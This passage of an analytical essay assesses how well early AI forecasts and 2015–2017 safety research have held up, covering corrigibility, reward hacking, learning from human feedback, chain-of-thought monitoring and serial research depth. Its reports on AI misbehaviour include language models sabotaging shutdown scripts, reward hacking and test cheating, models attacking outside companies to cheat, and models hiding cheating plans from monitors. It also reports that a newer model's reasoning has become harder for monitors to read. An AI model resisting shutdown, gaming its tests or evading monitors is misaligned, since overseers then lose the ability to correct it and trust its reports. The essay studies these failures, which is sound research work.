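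A set of contrasting scenarios serves a different purpose, which is to cover the main possibilities without betting on one. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress is fast, because AI automates research, or levels off, and by whether a single dominant actor controls development or several compete. It contains five core scenarios, each with two possible endings, and the think tank consulted an independent group of experts while developing them.

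A planner can test a policy against such a set of scenarios to find those in which it fails. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China show why this is worth doing. They may slow Chinese AI if the critical period comes soon, but Ord points out that by 2035 they will have given China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry, and could leave it ahead. He says that the White House considered this effect when drafting the restrictions but focused on shorter timelines. With a 2035 scenario, officials would have had to decide how much long-term harm to accept for an early benefit, though they still would not have known which date to believe.

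### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* was full of predictions that could be checked later. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the actual pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the story, so a score of 0.5 meant half the predicted speed. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A second grading in August put it at 70 to 90%. The table gives some of the individual results.

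| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading US company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Lead of 0 to 2 months |
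| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months behind on one index |
| China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Leading US company reaches security level three in mid-2026 | Probably not |

The overall scores depend heavily on how the writers combine the results. In February, the plain average of 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the writers averaged by category and got the lower figure. The length of programming task that AI could complete had two scores. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the writers' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their originally published graph, which contained an error.

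Some of the apparent speed-up from 65% to 70–90% may also come from a change in which predictions were graded. Before the August grading, the writers removed older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, when the score on the programming test was well below the prediction.

Their qualitative predictions were more accurate than their numerical ones. They had predicted that AI agents would struggle to win ordinary users in 2025 while changing the work of programmers and researchers, and both happened. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion. Walmart, for example, got disappointing results from a trial of OpenAI's checkout tool, while coding agents improved enormously. In August the writers thought their section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026, in which China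 consolidates its AI effort, was less accurate. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

The writers graded their own predictions, and readers have found some of the grades generous. One reader objected that the writers never name the company they think is in the lead, so nobody can check their prediction about the size of the lead. The same reader thought the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" was too vague to earn full marks.

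Kokotajlo's earlier forecast shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, with some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he had expected. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he too is a sympathetic judge.

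Some details of these scenarios lasted longer than others, which qualifies the common defence that the details date quickly but the thinking lasts. Predictions about politics and public opinion failed within about a year, while predictions about the general course of AI's abilities held up for several years in one case and over a year in the other. The largest claims remain open. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades another well-known forecast, marks the predictions of an intelligence explosion and of superintelligence as pending. We can therefore learn fairly little from a good score so far about the part of a scenario that matters most.

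A scenario's details can also stay useful when they turn out to be wrong. Kokotajlo now measures how fast events are moving along the path predicted in *AI 2027* and adjusts his forecast to match. He could not have done this with a vaguer story, though it would have been right more often. At 75% of the story's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

The danger is that other people misread the details. Ord notes that many news outlets reported 2027 as a firm prediction, though the writers meant it as an important illustration. He expects that if the year passes quietly, some people will treat the whole concern as discredited. The AI Futures Project moved back towards 2027 in its November update.

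### Does testing plans against several futures improve decisions?

The usual evidence that this kind of thinking lasts comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners wrote scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices, which came in 1973. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) how it had helped managers respond. Shell still publishes scenarios half a century later. It is harder to know whether they improved its decisions, since the main account comes from the man who ran the programme and nobody can observe how Shell would have done without them.

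Experiments have had more mixed results. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that working through scenarios made people's choices less dependent on how the options were worded and improved the quality of their decisions. But Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that when experts thought through several detailed futures for a country, they raised their estimates for many of them at once, until the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts were more prone to this error.

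The two findings are compatible: scenarios seem to help people notice weaknesses in a plan but make them worse at judging how likely each future is. A safety organisation could therefore use scenarios to find weaknesses in its plans and use another method to estimate probabilities. None of these studies followed an organisation for decades or involved transformative AI, so the claim that building scenarios helps over the long term is still an extrapolation.

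After *AI 2027*, its writers worked on the problem they had been unable to solve. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which includes an account of how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction. Readers can now test it as its writers tested their own happy ending, by looking for the month in which it stops being believable.

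## Which technical safety research of ten years ago is still useful?

Technical research has a longer record than scenario writing, so it is a better test of how much nearsightedness matters. Around 2016, safety researchers had no large language models like today's to study and had not agreed on how advanced AI would be built. If Ord was right that it is hard to choose direct work early, much of their work should look misdirected by 2026.

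Some of this research is still useful as a whole, but research can also stay useful only in part. Engineers may still face the problem a paper described, long after everyone has dropped its solution. Other researchers may keep using its concepts or its method. Or its only lasting benefit may be that writing it taught people the subject.

### Shutdown buttons and unproved statements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did much of the early work on agent foundations. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build a machine that lets people correct it. They studied the simple case of a machine with a shutdown button. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

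One proposal was to make the machine indifferent to the button. Suppose it expects 10 units of value if it carries on working, and 2 units if someone presses the button and it shuts down. It would then gain 8 units by disabling the button. To prevent this, the designers add a correction to the value of shutting down:

correction = (expected value if nobody presses) − (expected value if someone presses) = 10 − 2 = 8

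Both outcomes are now worth 10, so the machine gains nothing by blocking the button or by tricking someone into pressing it. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in any new machine it builds. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, so they left the problem open.

Mainstream laboratories soon took up the problem. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, wrote about safely interruptible systems in 2016 with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, listed safe interruptibility as its first problem. By 2025 the problem had appeared in real models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that several language models sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

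AI companies now try to train models to accept correction, so the problem and the concept have lasted, but the original method hasn't. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine human oversight. It relies on written principles and training examples, and doesn't visibly use the mathematics of utility indifference.

MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) is more abstract. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi can sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. In the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues treated such probabilities as market prices. They required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits by trading at those prices while risking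 only a limited sum, and proved that an algorithm can meet this standard.

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and no leading AI company is known to use it. Its value, if any, is in helping people think. Paul Christiano, a theorist already sympathetic to mathematical work, gave some evidence of this in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session. He had recently left OpenAI, where he managed the alignment team. He sometimes found logical inductors helpful as a source of examples or as a way to begin to understand a messy system, but he would have significantly preferred research that worked on alignment more directly.

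### The five problems of 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, started from the machine learning of their day. They wanted problems that researchers could experiment on at once, and thought that talk of superintelligence often became needlessly speculative. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

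- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot must learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although people can check its work only occasionally.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
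- **Distributional shift:** the robot learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

Later writers continued to use the list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applied its categories to assistants based on language models. But people can keep citing a list out of habit, so it matters more whether the problems appeared in later systems.

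Reward hacking is certainly still a problem. Amodei and colleagues thought it would probably become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reports that METR found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one test. It also reports that the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by a later Claude model at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working it out.

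The forecast was right about environments. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that models rarely try to cheat on easy programming problems and that more models try on harder ones. The evidence about more capable systems is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which stronger models generally cheated more, though each study found one company's models to be an exception. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite on long programming tasks. More capable models also cheat in more elaborate ways, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gave as a reason to expect more cheating in future.

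Amodei and colleagues also described six ways in which reward hacking can arise, and some of them closely fit later cases. One is a feedback loop: if a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, people click on them more, and a brief burst of popularity becomes permanent. In 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. To encourage a "nerdy" personality, it had built a reward model, a second AI that scores answers. Answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher, so models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used those models' output to train new ones.

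The concept has also been useful to theorists. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking and proved that almost every simplified stand-in for a true goal can be hacked. Companies also routinely test for it. For example, Anthropic (2026) included it in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Which remedies survived

The paper also allows a small test that hindsight can't easily distort, because Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible remedies for reward hacking in 2016, before anyone knew which would work. At least three have clear counterparts now:

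- They recommended careful engineering, including sandboxes that isolate a system from its reward signal. Rogero reports general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating.
- They suggested training a model of the reward in advance, and OpenAI's goblin-loving reward model is a recent example of one.
- They proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, which it calls a honeypot.

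"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) warned that a capable system could recognise a trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways. OpenAI lists a similar problem, its model's awareness of being evaluated, among the limits of its own alignment tests.

The other seven remedies are harder to find in current practice, at least in the form the paper described. One was to train a system so that it couldn't learn how its reward was calculated, but models now often reason explicitly about how to fool the grader.

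Two of the newer remedies that Rogero discusses are missing from the 2016 list. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that when it hacks, it is at least following instructions and doesn't learn to defy them. Nobody fully understands why this works, and researchers have found gaps in it. The other is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Both depend on systems that can read instructions and write in ordinary language, so either would have been hard to invent in 2016. Here nearsightedness did matter, because the researchers described the problem well but mostly couldn't foresee the tools for dealing with it.

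Their work on side effects has a similar history. A robot penalised for any difference between the present state of a room and its original state would resist all change, including changes made by people. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing would be better, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A spinning fan also causes trouble, because whether it counts as constant or changing depends on how the designer describes the room.

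Language models have made some of this less urgent. They learn much of the common sense about vases from text, without anyone writing a formula for disturbance. But they still harm bystanders. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their own tests. Models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months before a crash exposed them in early July. Rogero treats all this as reward hacking, but it also fits the 2016 descriptions of side effects and unsafe exploration.

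Safe exploration and distributional shift are still useful research topics, but this is weaker evidence of foresight. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that both already had a sizeable literature, so mainstream researchers had recognised both problems without help from the safety field.

### Learning from human preferences

For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the reward from a small number of human judgements. They suggested trying this first on Atari games. Christiano, Amodei and four other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did so a year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

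Their method has three steps, which run together. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each clip a score *R* that predicts such choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. Finally, the system learns by reinforcement to earn high scores from the reward model. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, though none of them could easily have written a formula for a good one.

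Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train language models to follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year. Companies have since changed many details and added other kinds of training, but they still use reward models.

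A method for training simulated robots also worked on a technology that its inventors weren't using. The method needs only behaviour that people can compare, and people can compare two answers as easily as two backflips by a simulated robot.

Training with human feedback also still has its main weakness, which is that people can misjudge what a model has done. In the early experiments, a simulated claw learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it seemed to be grasping the ball to the person comparing video clips. In 2025, Anthropic found that a model which had learned to hack its rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero reports that training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but left it in more complex tasks. People who can tell which of two chat replies is better may still miss a flaw in thousands of lines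 of code.

### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Current "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps, or have another AI read them, to look for signs of cheating. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI model in training wrote that it could make a checking function always return "true". The plan would have been much harder to infer from the finished code alone.

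This safeguard depends on a particular design, as researchers knew early on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues contributed to a mid-2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported. Other OpenAI research from that year had found that if developers penalise a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it can learn to hide the plans and go on cheating.

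Little more than a year later, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

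The method still works. OpenAI said its findings came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Keeping reasoning readable remains a core goal of OpenAI's research.

Reading models' chains of thought will have been worthwhile even if the method works for only a few more years. Much of the evidence that reward hacking is deliberate comes from chains of thought. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of the hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. Those findings will still be available if later models stop writing down their reasoning.

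### What lasted

The last column of the table gives each line of work a grade based on what people still use. These grades are judgements, and someone else might reasonably change a few.

| Research | What researchers did | Position in 2026 | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (2015) | Described the shutdown problem and tried to solve it with utility functions | Companies train models to accept correction by other means | Problem and concept |
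| Logical induction (2016) | Proved that an algorithm can give sensible probabilities to unproved statements | No known use in leading models; helps some theorists think | Perhaps the concept |
| Reward hacking (2016) | Described six causes and ten possible remedies | Companies and outside groups measure it routinely | Problem, concept and a few remedies |
| Side effects (2016) | Proposed penalties for disturbing the environment | Models still harm bystanders; the penalties play little part in training them | Problem |
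| Scalable oversight (2016) | Proposed learning from a few human judgements | Works for chat, but people struggle to check complex tasks | Problem, concept and method |
| Safe exploration and distributional shift (2016) | Reviewed earlier research and listed open questions | Both problems persist | Problems, which were already well known |
| Human preferences (2017) | Trained a reward model on people's choices between clips | Companies still use reward models to train chatbots | Method |
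| Reading written reasoning (2025) | Monitored chains of thought for signs of cheating | In use, but less informative in OpenAI's newest model | Too early to say |

Some of the people who did this research have also stayed in the field. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, where Olah works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, co-founded Transluce, which has measured how often coding models mislead their users in practice. Christiano argued in 2021 that it was valuable for companies to have teams that apply the best available safety methods to their newest models. Such teams can avoid simple failures when time is short, and can test and adopt big new ideas from other researchers. A team can do this even if its first papers were wrong.

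It is hard to know how much of this we owe to the early researchers. The table covers a handful of projects, which people remember mainly because they lasted or because MIRI was prominent. A fair sample would include dozens of forgotten papers from the same years and would probably make early work look worse.

Mainstream researchers might also have done the most successful work anyway. Amodei and colleagues cited an earlier study that had already used direct human feedback as a reward. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make language models follow instructions, and someone would surely have tried asking people which answers they liked. *Coding or Cheating?* describes reward hacking that researchers found without looking for it. They were building training tasks for coding models and noticed the cheating when they examined the hardest ones. Early safety research may have saved such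 researchers time by giving them a name for what they saw, but they would have seen it regardless.

Research can also stay useful without making the world safer. When asked how his research might prove harmful, Christiano said, among other things, that alignment methods might hasten dangerous AI, because developers may need those methods to build or profit from powerful systems. The success of ChatGPT makes that worry more credible.

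### Would it have been better to wait?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most early work on AI risk is premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He said they wouldn't have known enough to do anything useful, and that founding a field to study nuclear war then would have been absurd.

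He also says that engineers do anticipate failures that never happen, but usually by working from a concrete design. The designers of a nuclear plant can ask what would follow if a particular pipe burst, but not if all they have is an abstract description of the plant. Most problems also show up on a small scale first, as car crashes do, so people can learn from them before they become disastrous. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) adds that waiting saves resources, because money invested now will pay for far more analysis later.

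Hanson wants some researchers to remain, because someone has to keep asking whether it is time to start. He thought 100 would probably be enough, and perhaps even 10. A larger group might raise so many false alarms that nobody would listen when the danger became real. He makes an exception for AI that leaps far ahead of everything else without warning, since people would have to prepare for that in advance. He considers such a leap unlikely, because innovation in most fields comes mainly from many small improvements.

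The record supports Hanson on methods. Most of the remedies proposed in 2016 still have no clear use, and researchers developed some of the most useful ones after they had real language models to examine. Reward hacking also appeared in harmless forms years before it led to cyberattacks, as when a simulated boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. *Concrete Problems* is closer to Hanson's advice than it may seem, because it discusses failures that had already happened. Programs had exploited glitches in video games, and an evolved circuit that was meant to keep time had picked up radio signals from a nearby computer.

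Hanson did much worse on timing. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that this explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI risk. Hanson's rule was that people should start building a field about as far ahead as the field takes to build. The rule is sound, but it is of little use to someone who misjudges by decades when the field will be needed. By that rule, the work of 2016 and 2017 was well timed, since OpenAI was using it in a major product within six years.

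David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, defended mathematical safety research in 2023, after many people in the field had given up on it as too slow. He claimed that many safety experiments study problems that theorists had identified years earlier. *Concrete Problems* supports this claim. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own reward signal. They noted that previous work on the problem had been mostly theoretical, and based one of their proposed experiments on a theorist's thought experiment about a machine that can distort its own perceptions.

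Manheim made three further points:

- Timelines are uncertain, and if policy slows AI down, slow research may have time to succeed.
- Methods that align AI of roughly human ability may fail on AI far beyond it, so people may still need deeper theory after the first success.
- Mathematicians who move into the field aren't necessarily suited to experimental work, so theory may cost less in lost experiments than it seems.

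He conceded that research on agent foundations was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, and that its influence so far might be more conceptual than direct. Theorists found problems that still matter, but nobody has yet shown that their theorems make a deployed model safer. A commenter also warned that research on how an ideal machine would plan can help people build machines that plan better.

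### Leó Szilárd's early warning

People often cite the physicist Leó Szilárd as someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and acted in time. Katja Grace investigated whether the story is true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked at the time.

Szilárd's technical foresight was excellent. He predicted that physicists could set off a nuclear chain reaction, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times more powerful than existing bombs, and that such weapons could be crucial in the conflict with Germany. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before anyone built a nuclear weapon.

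The patent achieved little. Patents usually make inventions public, so Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, asked the historian how this one was supposed to help. Szilárd may have wanted to keep the idea secret or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

Szilárd had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference, because Germany ended up far behind the United States for unrelated reasons. He and Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, which led to a government committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

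Szilárd is a counterexample to Hanson's claim that people can't usefully foresee problems without a concrete design. He correctly foresaw the problem in 1934 without one. But his most effective work came around 1939, after physicists had discovered fission and had particular results to keep secret.

He also misjudged the politics, even though he had identified the right technology a decade ahead. *Are you really in a race?* points out that he kept the chain reaction secret and, after the war, opposed nuclear weapons for decades, yet he pushed for the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered before the United States had tested its first weapon. By July 1945 he was petitioning the government to restrict the bomb's use against Japan, and he regretted the results of the project he had helped to start.

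One physicist's career is too little evidence to decide how early people should work on AI. Ord (2022) warns against using the history of the atomic bomb as a map, and compares it to a traveller's account of a nearby country. The history may alert planners to dangers they would otherwise overlook.

### Signs that research will last

The clearest pattern is that descriptions of problems have stayed useful longer than proposed solutions. In 2015 and 2016, researchers described several problems in terms of goals, rewards and human supervision, without assuming much about how engineers would build AI systems, and those descriptions still apply. We can be moderately confident in this pattern because it holds across most of the table and also within the ten remedies for reward hacking, the one list that wasn't chosen with hindsight. However, the comparison favors problems because a broad description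 is easier to fit to later events than a specific method is, so some of the apparent foresight may just be vagueness.

Methods seem to last longer when they require little of the system they are used on. Learning from preferences requires only behaviour that a person can compare. Penalties for side effects require a formal description of the environment, and chain-of-thought monitoring requires a model that writes its reasoning down. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because it rests on one clear success.

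Methods also last when they help companies sell products. Human feedback made chatbots more useful, and companies have a reason to stop coding models from cheating because it annoys paying customers. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may make the model less efficient, which gives companies a reason to abandon that safeguard. Commercial value is probably the best single predictor of whether a method will survive, but it is a poor guide to what a safety researcher should work on, because companies are most likely to develop the profitable methods without the researcher's help.

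## What is serial depth, and when does a chain of research not fit the window?

A mathematician who starts a 20-year project in 2026 needs the window to stay open until 2046. If it might close in 2036, a hundred colleagues could help her finish by then only if they can work on different parts of the project at the same time.

Suppose a small project has four steps, each a job for one person. Someone first spends three years defining what it would mean for an AI to accept correction. A theorist then spends four years working out how to train for it, while an experimenter spends two years building tests. When both have finished, an engineer spends three years training and testing a model. The project contains 12 person-years of work, so one person would need 12 years to finish it. Two or more people would need ten, because the longest chain of steps (definition, theory, engineering) takes that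 long.

Those ten years are the project's serial depth. If a shortcut lets the theorist finish in one year instead of four, the project takes eight years, not seven, because the engineer now has to wait for the tests.

### The shortest possible time

Let W be the total work in person-years, D the serial depth in years, and N the number of workers. Then:

time needed ≥ the larger of W ÷ N and D

The first limit holds because N people can do at most N person-years of work in a year. The second holds because nobody can start a step before the steps it needs are finished. A project with few staff usually runs into the first limit, so hiring helps. Once N exceeds W ÷ D, the second limit is the stricter one.

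The real time also depends on how much other work people can do while the chain is running. In the worst case they can do none until it ends, and the project takes D + (W − D) ÷ N. If the workers are interchangeable and nobody sits idle while a step is ready, the project finishes between the two figures. The table gives both for a project with 100 person-years of work and a serial depth of ten years.

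| Workers | Shortest possible time | Time if everything else waits for the chain | Speed-up in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years | 1 |
| 5 | 20 years | 28 years | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 years | 19 years | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 years | 10.9 years | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 10.1 years | 9.9 |

Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves less than a year.

Computer designers met this limit when they began to connect many processors. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing went on managing data, and that this housekeeping seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third. Parallel machines could therefore run at most five to seven times as fast as sequential ones. His paper contained no equations, but people now state his argument as a formula called Amdahl's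 law, in which s is the serial share of the work:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ s. If s is 0.1, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold. The last column of the table follows this formula with s = 0.1, since ten of the project's 100 person-years are serial.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups that seemed to contradict the law. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors ran three engineering programs between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast as a single processor would have. The serial share of these programs was 0.4 to 0.8%, so Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. The results differ because people with a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid. The parallel part grows while the serial part stays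 much the same. If 10% of the running time is serial, 100 processors can do about 90 times as much work as one processor in the same time.

So how much a serial step matters depends on what safety requires. If it requires testing as many models in as many ways as possible before a deadline, Gustafson's measure is the right one and a large field is worth having. But if it requires one particular result at the end of a chain, extra researchers can answer many other questions without producing that result any sooner.

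### Adding people to a late project

These formulas assume that adding workers creates no extra work. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks gave two reasons why it does on large programming projects. Somebody has to train each newcomer, and people whose tasks depend on each other have to talk. If every pair must coordinate, n people form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred.

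Suppose a project contains 100 person-years of perfectly divisible work, and each pair of workers spends a week of labour (0.02 person-years) on coordination. A team of 50 finishes in about two and a half years. A team of 100 takes about two years, half of which goes on coordination. A team of 200 takes about two and a half years, the same as the team of 50. Managers can reduce coordination by dividing a project into modules whose teams rarely need to talk, but they have to know where to divide it, and researchers on an unfamiliar problem often don't.

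In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. If only that part was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work. That leaves five people with seven person-months of work and one month to go. They also have to divide the job again and test it for longer, so they finish about as late as the original three would have. Brooks summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", and admitted that he was oversimplifying outrageously.

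There is also a limit to how fast a field can grow. Brooks (1974) cited an estimate from Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost nine years. He also cited figures from Joel Aron, an IBM manager, for nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year when their work involved very few interactions, and 1,500 when it involved many.

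These figures come from programming projects around 1970 that were far shorter than an alignment research programme. They are good evidence that hiring late is a poor remedy, but they do little to show that any chain of safety research takes decades. Ord had doubts about serial depth for much the same reason.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would need ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chains that can run in parallel but take 25 years each.

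In this model W is 1,000 and D is 25, so the speed-up can't exceed 1,000 ÷ 25, or fortyfold. The four chains make up a tenth of the work, but they don't limit the speed-up to tenfold because they can run at the same time. Forty competent people could do everything in exactly 25 years, with four working on the chains and the other 36 each completing five of the five-year pieces in turn.

If AGI is 26 years away, the work finishes with a year to spare. If AGI arrives two years sooner, no number of researchers can finish the chains in time. Soares called losing those two years "a death sentence", even if people got all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange. That parallel work could start 21 years late and still finish on time, so people gain nothing from the exchange.

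Soares was answering researchers who advance AI capabilities (what AI systems can do) and argue that their work helps alignment even more. Some say that two units of alignment progress justify one unit of capabilities progress. Others say that alignment will be easier once there is an advanced AI to study, because the best minds will then join in and money will follow. He doubted that people would respond so well, and replied that even if they did, they would add researcher-years, not calendar years. He expected a handful of calendar years at most after the first rudimentary AGI. If serial chains of research are the bottleneck, a researcher who brings AGI closer to speed up parallel work gives up scarce calendar years for more plentiful researcher-years.

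Soares made a partial exception for agent foundations. This work might also advance capabilities, but he thought its contribution to alignment was much more serial and its researchers were less likely to publish results that AI companies would rush to use.

### What makes research serial

Soares said that the toy model simplified his actual view. He placed research on a scale from observing the behaviour of existing systems, which many people can do at once, to finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, which he considered the most serial.

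Some results depend on earlier ones. Nobody can prove a theorem about safe agents before someone has defined "safe" precisely enough. Similarly, a programmer may find a second fault only after fixing the first. Brooks observed that people discover the gaps and contradictions in their ideas only when they try to carry them out. A researcher can sometimes guess an intermediate result and carry on, but if the guess is wrong she has to repeat the later steps.

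A study of whether people come to rely too heavily on an AI adviser over three years takes three years to run. A laboratory can run fifty such studies in the same three years, but if the design of a second study depends on the results of the first, the two together take six years.

Rethinking a subject also takes time, and much of the work happens in one person's head. Soares's examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thought such work was hard to do unless a researcher withdraws for several years to rework the basic concepts. Several people can attempt this independently, but they can't easily divide the work among themselves.

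The longest delay Soares describes is training a new generation. He reads the history of mathematics and physics as showing that fields often grow up around subtly bad concepts. Their founders develop enough technical machinery for students to see the problem clearly, and some of those students are young enough to find a new way of looking at it. If alignment needs three such rounds, 25 years allows only about eight years for each, which Soares considered fast. His argument that alignment will take decades relies heavily on this pattern, but it was his impression of several fields, and he did not measure how long their chains had been.

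### When nobody knows how long the chain is

The sudden failure in the toy model comes from assuming that the chain takes exactly 25 years. With a 26-year window, the chain can lose a whole year and still finish in time, but it can't lose any more than that. Nobody knows the length of a real chain that precisely.

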